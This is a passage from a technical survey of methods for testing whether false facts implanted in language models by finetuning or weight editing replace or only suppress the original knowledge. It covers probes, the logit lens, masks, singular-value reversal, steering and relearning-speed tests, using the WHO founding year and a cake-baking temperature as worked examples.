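When the researchers gave the models the system prompt saying they had just been fine-tuned on something false, the probe's support for the new answers fell more in prompted models than in SDF models. This agrees with the questioning tests, where the same instruction exposed prompted models. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice statements with short conversations, the probe's support for the implanted facts was more moderate, but it was also high in the unedited model, which had no implant to find. The probe therefore failed in this setting, and the researchers suspect that it didn't transfer well to conversations.

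The experiment also lacks a third answer for comparison. If the probe classifies 350°F as false in the edited model and the replacement succeeded, it should rate 350°F about as false as other wrong temperatures, such as 400°F. The WHO's founding year gives a cleaner comparison, because general knowledge doesn't make any of the neighbouring years more plausible than the others. If 1948 scores higher than 1947 and 1950, the model still has some support for the original answer. A much lower score also singles 1948 out as the original, perhaps because the training text argued against it. The tester should therefore look for a difference in either direction and compare it with the same difference in a reference model, if one exists.

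### A probe that looks for any difference

The standard probe measures resemblance along a direction learned from general knowledge. Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any direction separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. At layer 15, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every fact. They call this an *adversarial probe* because its training data includes implanted falsehoods labelled as false.

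The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all five about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Only the three earlier events are relevant to whether a fact was replaced, because their false versions contradicted what people had written before the cutoff. But the five pre-cutoff events include the extinction of Jedek, a little-known language of Peninsular Malaysia, and the collapse of an Estonian coalition. A model with 8 billion weights may have known little about some of these events, in which case there was little to replace.

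Slocum and colleagues describe the facts that got past the probe as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which goes slightly beyond the evidence. Their method searches for one direction that works for many unrelated facts, so it could miss a direction specific to a single fact. For example, a model might no longer represent the false result of the Kansas vote as untrue, yet still represent the real margin of defeat elsewhere in its activations.

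### Why a falsehood might be separable

A probe might separate an implanted falsehood from truths because the model still represents it as false, which is the obvious explanation, or because the falsehood sounds implausible. A model that had never read a baking temperature could still represent frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla as bad advice, so the probe could succeed on the cake fact even if the model hasn't kept 350°F. The probe might also be detecting how the fact got into the model. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a fact just because a probe can distinguish it from truths, which is partly why they implanted the 20 true facts as a control.

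To find out what the probe used, the researchers compared it with directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many entries respond to a recognisable kind of text. For this analysis, they defined the probe's direction as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, then inspected the 20 dictionary entries that overlapped with it most.

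Some of the entries were what one would expect. Those that respond to false geographical claims and conspiracy theories pointed away from the probe's truth direction, as did one that responds to impossible scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90 percent of the speed of light. Entries for normal data and for cautious, traditional choices pointed towards truth. The researchers think this last group reflects the synthetic documents, which contain words for surprise and shock much more often than ordinary web text.

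The entry for impossible scenarios is the best hint of suppression here, because a model that represents baking cakes at 450°F as hypothetical presumably still represents the usual temperature as real. But the analysis only compares two directions, so it doesn't show that this entry was active when the model read the implanted falsehoods.

The surprise words also point to a gap in the control. Although the researchers trained this probe on the implanted true facts as well, it still overlapped with the entries for normality. Documents about a familiar true fact are less likely to call it astonishing, so true facts can control for the general style of synthetic documents without controlling for surprise. The tester could instead implant true facts that most people find surprising, or remove expressions of surprise from all the documents.

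### Traces of when the model learned something

Activations can also show how recently a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts about famous people in sequence. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use pretraining to recognise the person. They then asked about each string with a question the model hadn't seen in training and recorded the activations.

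The average activations for each set lay along a line, in the order the model was trained on the sets. A linear probe could tell people in the first set from people in the last, even people it hadn't been trained on, with over 90 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was less accurate at telling neighbouring sets apart. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start of training, accuracy fell to 50 percent, which shows that the order of training produced the signal.

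The signal was hard to remove. After thirty more passes over a shuffled mixture of all six sets, the probe's accuracy was still about 63 percent. The researchers also matched the two groups on 13 statistics, including activation size and the model's confidence, and the probe still worked at most token positions. They then fine-tuned a model to identify which of two training stages a string came from, and it was right for 79.8 percent of the strings held out of fine-tuning. So a model can use the information, although nobody has shown that it does so without being taught.

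A probe trained to tell implanted falsehoods from older truths could use this recency signal to classify facts by age. True facts implanted in the same run are a good control because they are equally recent. If the tester shuffles the true and false documents together, neither group should have its own recency signal.

The signal may also be weaker for an overwritten fact than in these results, because the strings were new to the model, whereas the WHO appears throughout its pretraining text. In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put every person in both of two training stages but asked different questions in each. Probes correctly identified the stage in which a question had appeared only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training removed the signal completely. This is closer to the WHO case, in which the model learned about the organisation long ago and about 1949 only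 recently. The experiments also used small models and simple data, so the sizes of these effects in a large model are uncertain.

### Traces of training on one subject

Fine-tuning on a single topic leaves a different kind of trace, which appears even when the model reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, ran each model on them before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences in middle-layer activations. They converted the averages into words with the logit lens and with a related method that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which token the model predicts. For a small model trained on the false cake facts, the top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52.

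The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which they had trained with SDF, and asked GPT-5 to work out what each had learned. With the activation differences and up to five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the broad topic for 91 percent of them. Without the differences, it identified the topic for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training document is about cakes, so the model can predict them better by always favouring cake-related text. When they replaced the affected part of the activations with the values from before fine-tuning, the model predicted the training documents worse. Two of the three models they tested this on became better at predicting ordinary text.

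These traces show that the model was trained on cakes, but not whether it still holds 350°F as the answer. They would be very useful to an auditor looking for tampering, but a tester judging replacement should mainly keep them from distorting the probe. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector d to every hidden state, every statement's score changes by w·d. If w·d is −3, scores of 2 for 1949 and −1 for 1948 would become −1 and −4. A probe trained on the unedited model would then classify both as false, although the difference between them would still be 3. So the tester should train the probe on the edited model, as Slocum and colleagues did, and compare scores within each pair as well as against the threshold.

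Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removes most of the trace. Minder and colleagues reduced it substantially with one web page for every ten synthetic documents, and with equal numbers no agent reliably identified the topic. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

This affects how to read the two experiments of Slocum and colleagues. Their usual SDF runs include web text, but the run for the adversarial probe did not, because it was already expensive, with 1.6 million documents (40,000 on each of 40 facts). A corpus on 40 topics is less uniform than a corpus on one, but a model trained only on synthetic documents could still carry stronger traces than the models from the usual runs, which could make its implanted facts easier to separate.

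### Truth directions that move with the context

A probe trained in one context can give reversed results in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 model, using general yes-or-no questions such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer to every question. After this instruction and a few examples, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

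The probe might have learned which answer was appropriate to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day instruction. This probe was less sensitive to the instruction, but it still failed in longer conversations. They replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which a model comes to describe itself as a god. Scores stayed roughly the same for general science questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation. It made little difference that other models had written the conversations. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

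Testers usually validate a probe on general facts and then apply it to the overwritten one. That check can't guarantee the probe works on the overwritten fact's subject, because in these conversations a probe would have passed on general facts after the relevant answers had already reversed. The finding may also explain why prompted models passed the standard probe. A persuasive system prompt about cakes is also context, so it could change which cake statements the model represents as true without changing what it has stored.

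Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the directions turn. For each statement, they subtracted the activations behind a false response from those behind a true one, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, and calculated the angle between the two resulting directions. In four models, the two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. In three of these models, the angle grew again in the later layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it.

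If a passage turns the direction by 60 degrees without changing its length, a fixed probe aligned with the old direction detects half the separation, and at 90 degrees it detects none. A low score after a change of context may therefore mean only that the probe is no longer aligned with the direction.

Probe results also depend on the kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that factual truth becomes distinct from superficial features, such as negation, only in the middle layers, while arithmetic truth continues to emerge through the late layers. Instructions to judge correctness changed the direction a probe learned. So a probe that works on "The WHO dates from 1949" may not work on "The WHO's thirty-seventh anniversary fell in 1986", which requires arithmetic too. Before probing related knowledge, a tester should check the probe on calculations with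 unedited dates.

### Reading candidate answers layer by layer

A truth probe needs a complete statement, but the logit lens can read candidate answers while the model is still working one out. After the last layer, a transformer normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to the hidden state after any earlier layer l:

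p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

For the WHO, the tester stops the prompt just before the year and records the probabilities of 1948, 1949 and 1947 at every layer. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the original answer's advantage at layer l is

z_l(1948) − z_l(1947)

Suppose the logits at a middle layer are 9 for 1949 (the new answer), 6 for 1948 (the original answer) and 4 for 1947 (a neighbouring year). 1949 is then about 20 times as probable as 1948, but 1948 is still about 7 times as probable as 1947. If a reference model doesn't show this gap between 1948 and 1947, the edited model is still computing something about 1948, and a stronger signal is outweighing it.

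Some models split years into two tokens, such as "194" and "8". All three candidates then share their first token, so the tester has to add "194" to the prompt and compare the final digits. The cake temperature is usually easier to test, because many models represent 350 and 450 as single tokens.

Researchers have used the lens on edited models, though mostly to follow the new answer. *STEAM* (2025) found that the probability of an edited answer rises sharply from the middle layers, while the probability of unedited knowledge rises gradually over many layers. The sharp rise fits the proposal in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that an edited layer writes an unusually strong signal. The rise is a sign that the edit is poorly integrated, but it doesn't show whether the original answer is still there.

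Xie and colleagues tracked the original answer while studying why misleading prefixes make edited models revert. They applied the lens to the inputs and outputs of each MLP and attention block at the end of the prompt. The MLPs consistently lowered the original answer's probability, while some attention blocks in later layers raised it considerably. Copying from the prefixes could again explain the increase, so the tester should apply the lens to a prompt that mentions no year.

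The lens is least reliable in the early layers, because training fits W_U to the last layer's hidden states. An early state could encode 1948 in a form that W_U can't decode. The tester should therefore find the layers where the lens shows 1948 in the unedited model, and draw conclusions only from those layers.

### Controls for each confound

| What could distort the reading | Control |
|---|---|
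| The probe fits noise, or the tester picks a lucky layer | Test on facts left out of the training, and choose the layer on separate data |
| The probe detects implausibility | Score the same statements in the unedited model, along with equally plausible falsehoods that nobody implanted |
| The probe detects synthetic training or recency | Implant true facts with the same pipeline, in the same shuffled run |
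| The probe detects the language of surprise | Include surprising true facts, or remove words of surprise from every document |
| Training on one topic shifts all activations | Mix in web text, train the probe on the edited model and compare scores within pairs |
| The context reverses the truth direction | Repeat the test with an empty prompt, a prompt that urges doubt and a role-play prompt, using questions on the same topic |
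| The probe or lens favours any nearby answer | Compare 1948 with 1947 and 1950, in a reference model too if possible |

The unedited model is useful in almost every row, but implanting true facts takes as much work as implanting false ones. A tester with limited resources could start with the WHO example instead of the cake example, because its two years are about equally plausible and there is little need to control for implausibility.

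### When the probe finds nothing

Failing to find 1948 in the model's activations is weak evidence that the model has lost it, partly because linear probes can miss facts that models can recall. Mehri and Schütze tested eleven models on 70 kinds of fact, such as which continent a place is in. For some kinds, a model could pick out the correct answers well, but a linear probe on its activations for the subject did poorly at identifying them.

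The researchers gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra", and fine-tuned the models to give the labels for some places without explaining the rule. They then asked about places left out of the training. A model that had learned that Paris goes with "crab" could get Munich right only by using its existing knowledge that both are in Europe. The better a probe could read the original facts before fine-tuning, the better the model did on the new places, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for how well the model recalled the original facts and three other factors.

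The study measured whole categories of unedited facts, so its result may not apply to single overwritten facts. If it does, the model may still be able to recall, when asked, a founding year that no probe can read, but later training may be less likely to build on that year.

A probe also reads only the activity that a particular input produces. An edit can leave other routes to a fact intact, so a tester who recorded activations only for the phrase "World Health Organization" could miss a date that a differently worded question would still activate. Testing with several phrasings, aliases and reversed questions helps, but no list of inputs covers everything the weights could produce.

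If a probe finds 1948 in the activations, the original answer survives, but it may not affect what the model writes, because activations can contain information that the rest of the network never uses. To find out whether the old answer has an effect, the tester has to change the activations or the weights and see whether the model's answer changes.

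## Trying to restore the old answer by steering or by undoing weight changes

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a probe, because the tester looks at the model's answers. The tester makes a general change to the activations or weights, unrelated to the WHO, then asks for the founding year again. If the model now answers 1948 much more often than 1947 or 1950, the year must have come from the model, because the change didn't contain it.

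The choice of intervention can itself supply the old answer. Suppose a tester tries 20 strengths of an intervention at each of 30 layers and reports the one setting that makes the model answer 1948. Choosing one of 600 settings can convey up to log₂ 600, or about 9.2 bits, and picking one year out of a hundred takes only about 6.6 bits. The tester might therefore have selected 1948 instead of recovering it from the model. The tester can avoid this by choosing the setting on other facts and keeping it fixed when testing this one.

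### Setting up a recovery test

A tester with access to the weights could proceed as follows:

1. Overwrite several hundred facts, check that the model gives the new answers, and set half of the facts aside.
2. Use the other half to find one change that brings back original answers, and fix its layer and strength.
3. Apply that change to the facts set aside, with prompts that don't contain the original answers.
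4. Count how often the model gives the original answer, the new answer and an equally plausible third answer.
5. Measure what the change does to unedited facts and ordinary text.

The usual control is to repeat the test with random changes of the same size. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used a version of this control for lie detection. They scored the same data along 1,000 random directions in the model's activations and treated the middle 95 percent of the scores as the range chance could produce. A tester can calculate the same kind of range from the recovery rates of the random changes.

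If random changes bring back 1948 as often as the chosen one does, the tester hasn't found anything special about the chosen change, but the original answer may still be in the model. Random changes contain no information about the founding year, so if they produce 1948 far more often than 1947, the model is still biased towards 1948. The tester can compare 1948 with other years to check whether the original answer survived, and compare the chosen change with random ones to study how the edit works.

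The fifth step matters most in the cake example. A damaged model might answer 350°F because that number is common in all kinds of recipes, so the tester should check that the model still predicts ordinary text well. The tester should also apply the same intervention to a reference model that never learned a cake temperature.

### One mask for many edits

The most direct evidence about locate-and-edit methods comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All*. The researchers looked for a set of positions in the edited weight matrix that they could set to zero to undo any edit. To find them, they trained a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix, and multiplied each weight by the mask entry at its position.

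Each training example used a different edited fact, so the researchers loaded the matrix that ROME had produced for that fact and applied the same mask every time. They updated only the mask. The loss was

L = β·D + max(0, S − 0.10) + max(0, R + 3), where R = ln P(new) − ln P(original)

D measures how far the masked model's predictions are from those of the unedited model, and β scales it. S is the share of weights that the mask removes, so the second term penalises masks that remove more than 10 percent. The third term is zero once the original answer is at least e³ (about 20) times as probable as the new one.

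For ROME, they trained on 3,000 edits covering ten relations, such as a person's native language, and tested on 1,700 other edits of the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on a different batch of 1,000. The table gives the results on the unseen edits.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Original more probable than new | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
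|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the original answer was more probable than the new one in at most 7.2 percent of cases.

The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, so a mask over it could store a lot of information about the training facts. The mask could also have learned to favour common answers, because the 3,000 training facts had only 236 different original answers and the 1,700 test facts had only 204. The researchers therefore also tested it on 1,000 ROME edits from ten relations it had never seen. The original answer was still more probable than the new one for 77 percent of these edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent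 in Llama 3.2. A mask that only favoured common answers from the training relations would probably not do this well on new relations.

### Excess attention

To see what the mask changed, the researchers used the logit lens to split each answer's final logit into contributions from individual layers. In unedited GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits adds about 0.13 to the logit of the original answer. After the edit, it adds 4.55 to the logit of the new one. Taken alone, a contribution of 0.13 multiplies an answer's odds by about 1.1, and one of 4.55 by about 95.

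Attention in later layers then adds much more to the new answer than normal, which the researchers call *overattention*. The MLPs after the edited layer contribute about as much as before the edit, which the researchers take as a sign that they are still processing the original fact. In Llama 3.2 the edited layer changes less, and the sharp increase in attention's contribution comes later, at layers 19 to 21. With the mask in place, the extra contribution from attention disappears in both models, while the MLP contributions in GPT-2 XL stay much the same.

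They then ran ROME with the mask already active to test whether edits can succeed without the weights the mask removes. The success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that these weights are necessary for an edit to work, but that is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded.

### What the mask results leave open

The most important limit is that the 82 percent figure counts cases in which the original answer is more probable than the new one, even if the model would give a third answer. If the masked model assigned 5 percent to 1947, 2 percent to the original answer, 1948, and 1 percent to the new answer, 1949, this measure would count 1948 as restored. The researchers didn't compare the original with a third answer.

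Matching the unedited model's top prediction is a stricter measure, but that prediction may not be the fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5 percent, so its top prediction was probably often some other word, such as "the". Unedited Llama 3.2 gave the original answers an average of about 0.002 percent, and after ROME the new answers had only about 0.02 percent. The comparison for Llama is therefore between two answers it would almost never write, possibly because the researchers scored forms of the words that it rarely produces.

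The researchers also didn't test a random mask of the same size, so their results can't separate the effect of removing these particular weights from that of removing any 10 percent. They did compare the mask with simpler ways of choosing weights to remove. Zeroing the 30 percent of weights that the edit had changed most put the original answer ahead in over 90 percent of cases, but this method requires the original weights, which a fair test can't use.

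Removing the largest weights in the edited matrix had a similar effect only when 40 to 50 percent of the weights were removed. Setting weights to zero worked far better than restoring their values from before the edit. If the method worked by undoing the edit, restoring the old values should do at least as well, so zeroing probably works partly by disrupting the layer's output. This would also fit the finding that only 18 percent of the weights the learned mask removes are among those ROME changed most. The result is still useful evidence about the original answer, since a disrupted layer wouldn't favour that answer over its neighbours unless the model had kept something of it.

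The side effects were moderate, as measured by *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. In Llama 3.2, MEMIT raised it from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5.

### Dropping the strongest components

Youssef and colleagues reversed edits without any training, using a standard way to break up a matrix called *singular value decomposition*. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

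W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length one, and the σ values give the strength of each piece, in decreasing order. ROME's update is also a single rank-one piece. If the update has strength 100 and the strongest piece of the old matrix has strength 40, the first piece of the new matrix will be almost the same as the update, and deleting it will nearly restore the old matrix. If the update has strength 10, the decomposition will spread it over several pieces, mixed with parts of the old matrix.

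Both situations occurred. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98 (1 means the same direction). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where later pieces resembled the update more.

They then deleted the first *k* pieces for *k* from 1 to 15 and tested 310 edits, ten from each of 31 relations. They counted an original output as returned if the model's next token matched the unedited model's. The table shows the best setting for each model. The last column, obtained by subtraction, is the share of edits for which the model gave neither answer.

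| Model | Pieces deleted | Original output returns | New answer remains | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 11.0% |

The new answer goes away more often than the original comes back. Strict scoring is one of several reasons for this gap. For example, unedited GPT-2 XL calls David Beckham a "soccer player", and after the reversal it calls him a "footballer", which counts as a failure.

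Another is that the deleted pieces contained more than the edit. Unedited Llama 3 gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, and ROME changed it to Belgian. After the reversal, the model's answer was the United States. The edit is gone, but the original answer hasn't returned. It may have been lost with the deleted pieces, or it may still be in the model and need a more precise intervention to bring it back.

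The scoring can also be too generous. One edit made Qwen2.5 say that the music producer Bruce Fairbairn died in London. Both the unedited model and the reversed model continued the sentence with "the age of 8", which counts as a success although neither named a place. So the 94.5 percent measures how well the method restores the old output, which is slightly different from how often it restores a fact. A tester studying the WHO should score only the year.

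The main problem for Qwen2.5 was instead that the new answer remained after the reversal in 26 percent of cases. In one case, the model still gave Nissan as the creator of the BMW 5 Series.

Deleting the pieces did little other damage. On 100 passages of unrelated text, the researchers compared the continuations that GPT-J wrote with zero to 15 pieces deleted. The unedited model, which served as the control, wrote an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, so deleting the pieces barely changed its output. The edited models averaged 2.46. Llama 3 did about as well on six language and knowledge benchmarks after the reversal as before.

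The researchers also report the distance between each model's predictions and those of its unedited version. Deleting 15 pieces reduced this distance from 6.04 to 0.009 nats in GPT-2 XL, restoring the unedited model's behaviour almost completely. In Qwen2.5, the distance fell only from 8.99 to 1.53 nats, so the behaviour was only partly restored.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the strongest pieces removes all the edits in a matrix at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse chosen edits while leaving others in place. For each entry in the vectors u and v of the strongest pieces, they trained a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the entry. Training the gates requires a list of the edited facts to reverse, but not their original answers.

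Training the gates requires a target, and the unedited model isn't available in this setting. The researchers instead used the edited model with its strongest pieces deleted, as in the method of Youssef and colleagues. They trained the gates to match this model's predictions on the chosen facts, and penalized changes to the hidden states of any token except the subject's last one.

In the main test, they edited 100 facts and reversed 50. With ROME on the CounterFact dataset, GPT-2 XL's next token matched the unedited model's for 96 percent of the reversed facts, up from 21 percent before the reversal. For the 50 edits they wanted to keep, its next token matched the edited model's in 74 percent of cases. Deleting the strongest pieces would have kept only 21 percent of those edits. In Llama 3 8B, the figures were 76 percent for the reversed facts and 84 percent for the remaining ones.

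The researchers trained the gates on rewordings of the editing prompts, and the scores above also come from rewordings. The starting point was 21 percent because the edits often failed to change the answer to a reworded question. On the original editing prompts, where the edits had almost always worked, the gates reduced Mistral 7B's distance from the unedited model's predictions from 7.2 to 1.4 nats, so they hadn't merely learned to answer the reworded questions.

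The intervention's selectivity suggests that it does not restore the original answers by breaking the layer, since that would probably remove the other edits too. But the gates learn from a model that has already recovered the original answers, so the result is not independent evidence that the answers survived. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of that target model limits their method.

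The method did worse when each edit changed several layers. After MEMIT edits to Llama 3, 59 percent of the reversed facts matched the unedited model, and the model kept only 55 percent of the other edits. Using AlphaEdit to write the recovered predictions back into the model is simpler, and it kept more of the other edits on CounterFact but usually fewer on a second dataset.

### Attention heads that carry the original answer

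Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, which work in parallel and copy different information between tokens. Xie and colleagues examined the heads to explain why misleading text before a question makes edited models return to the original answer. They used the logit lens to measure the probability that each head's output gave to the original answer, then set the output to zero for every head where this probability was above 0.1.

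In Llama 3 8B Instruct after a ROME edit, this reduced the average probability of the original answer from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised that of the new answer from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. Across three models and two editing methods, the original answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points. The heads therefore contribute to the reversal, but without them the original answer usually remains more probable than the new one.

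They next split each head's output matrix into singular components and kept the 10 percent that most supported the original answer. In one head of Llama 3's last layer, these components alone put the original answer among the top five tokens in 73.5 percent of cases and the new answer in 1.5 percent. Removing the equivalent components from the important heads lowered the original answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 percent. In a version of Llama 3.2 3B trained to forget certain facts, the same procedure lowered the forgotten answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 percent.

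Different prompts may explain why this seems to contradict *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which attributes the new answer to attention in later layers and locates the surviving original fact in the MLPs. An attention head moves information from the tokens it attends to. If the prompt contains only an edited subject, the strong signal from the edited layer may dominate what the heads move, but if a prefix about the original answer comes first, the heads can pick up that answer from it.

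So copying could explain the results for the heads too. Also, a recovery test tries to bring the original answer back, whereas these experiments remove something to make it less likely. They show how the model uses a prefix that names 1948, but a model that no longer stored the year could use the same heads in the same way.

The control with 1947 in the prefix works here too. If the heads then carry 1947 about as strongly as they carried 1948, they are copying the year from the prefix. The tester could also leave out the prefix, set the heads that favour 1949 to zero, and see whether 1948 rises more than 1947.

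### Steering

Steering changes the activations while leaving the weights alone. At a chosen layer, the tester replaces the hidden state h with

h′ = h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. To remove a direction altogether, the tester subtracts the part of h that lies along it. Researchers had already used the method to look for surviving knowledge by 2024, when Seyitoğlu and colleagues published *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*.

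A reasonable direction would be the average hidden state on questions about overwritten facts minus the average on questions about untouched ones. If edits share a common signal, as the mask results suggest for ROME and MEMIT, subtracting this direction should weaken the new answers. The WHO must not be among the facts used to compute the direction, so that it contains nothing about the WHO. Averaging over 200 other facts would also leave almost nothing in it about any one of them.

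A tester could also steer along a general direction for truth, but such directions are unreliable. Al Zami and colleagues built directions from the difference between a model's activations when it role-played deceptive characters and honest ones. They also tested an existing direction of this type, which should score lies higher than honest answers, on a set of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B mostly lied by denying that it knew something. At layer 20, a random lie scored higher than a random honest answer with probability 0.148, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Steering along this direction at that layer might push the model the wrong way.

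They also compared lies with honest denials that used the same words. At the middle layer of Llama and Qwen, their three main role-play directions separated the two no better than random directions could. Another direction, built from the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can, separated them in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. A direction that works in one model may therefore fail in another, although these results come from reading activations, and steering could have different effects.

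In a small steering test, two of the role-play directions reduced how often the model disclosed a hidden fact, so steering can change whether a model reports something it knows. Steering that makes the model more forthcoming can help recover the original answer, but steering in the opposite direction could hide an answer that was about to appear. The tester should try both signs on the training facts, keep the better one, and report the result on the held-out facts.

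Suppose steering restores the original answer for 6 of 100 held-out facts and produces an answer that is neither the original nor the new one for 5. This is no evidence of suppression, and only very weak evidence of replacement. The steering direction might have been wrong, or right but applied at the wrong layer. The edit might also act through a different direction for each fact, in which case averaging across facts would miss it.

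### How far this applies to synthetic documents

None of the weight reversals or head experiments above used models trained with SDF. They mostly concern ROME and related methods, which write a strong signal in a known place. SDF trains the model on tens of thousands of varied documents, and nothing in that training requires the resulting update to be conspicuous.

Evidence from other editing methods suggests that this would make reversal harder. Youssef and colleagues could undo single MEMIT edits in at most 55 percent of cases on Qwen2.5 and 75 percent on Mistral 7B. With AlphaEdit, they had to delete 475 pieces from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL to restore 81 percent of the outputs. In Llama 3 they restored at most 64 percent, after deleting 2,162 pieces, more than half of each matrix.

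They also trained models to work out the new answer from the edited weights, without seeing the question. This succeeded for at least 88 percent of ROME edits but fewer than 3 percent of AlphaEdit edits. They attribute the difference to AlphaEdit leaving the new answer less prominent in the weights. So the success of a reversal depends both on whether the original answer survived and on how easy the edit is to find.

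If a general change to an SDF model brought back 350°F far more often than the same change did in a reference model, the original answer would have survived. If deleting the strongest pieces had no effect, SDF might have replaced the original answer, or its update might lie outside those pieces.

When SDF is done with LoRA, the update is stored separately from the pretrained weights, so a tester can multiply it by 0.5 or 0.1 and bring back the original answer. This only subtracts part of the edit, so it doesn't show whether the fact was replaced or only suppressed. The tester should merge the update into the weights and use only the merged version.

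A fair test would need many overwritten facts. At the price Slocum and colleagues paid for documents, 200 facts would cost about $16,000 before any training. A cheaper option is to put 40 false facts into one model, use 20 to find a mask or direction, and test it on the other 20. But if the test restored none of those 20 original answers, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

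The tester also has to guess whether the edit takes the form of a few strong pieces, a shared set of weights or a common direction. Further training doesn't require this guess, because it can adjust all the weights at once.

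## Measuring how fast the old answer is relearned

To look for the original answer without guessing how an edit works, a tester can fine-tune the edited model on that answer, 1948, and count the steps it takes before the model gives that year again. Each step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text, and the count measures the model's *relearning speed*. If the weights still hold most of what the model learned about 1948, training only has to make it accessible again, which should take fewer steps than teaching the year from nothing.

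The main weakness of this test, as Deeb and Roger point out, is that it has no reliable baseline. A model that gives 1948 after six training steps may still have had the year stored, or six steps may be enough to teach it any year.

### Counting the steps saved

The tester can supply part of the baseline by training two copies of the edited model, one on sentences that give 1948 and the other on the same sentences with 1947. Everything else stays the same, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Training stops when the model gives the trained year in response to wordings it hasn't seen. The tester then computes

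saving = 1 − (steps to 1948) / (steps to 1947)

and repeats the procedure on a reference model that never learned a founding year for the WHO and went through the same edit to 1949. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Steps to 1948 | Steps to 1947 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model | 6 | 30 | 80% |
| Reference model | 28 | 30 | 7% |

The edited model takes 80 percent fewer steps to relearn the original answer, 1948, than to learn a neighbouring year. The reference model takes only 7 percent fewer, which could be due to chance or a slight general bias toward 1948. The 73-point difference is good evidence that the edited model still retains some information about the original answer. If the reference model had also taken about 80 percent fewer steps, the fast return of 1948 would not have been evidence of suppression.

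The training steps must also be small enough to show differences in relearning speed. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a tiny transformer with about 810,000 weights until it completed a sentence with a secret number every time. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the number, then trained on the secret until its probability passed 90 percent. Relearning took one step after an edit to the attention weights that carry content between tokens, and three steps after an edit to the feed-forward block. A linear probe still classified the secret's text as memorised with perfect accuracy after the edits. They conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed.

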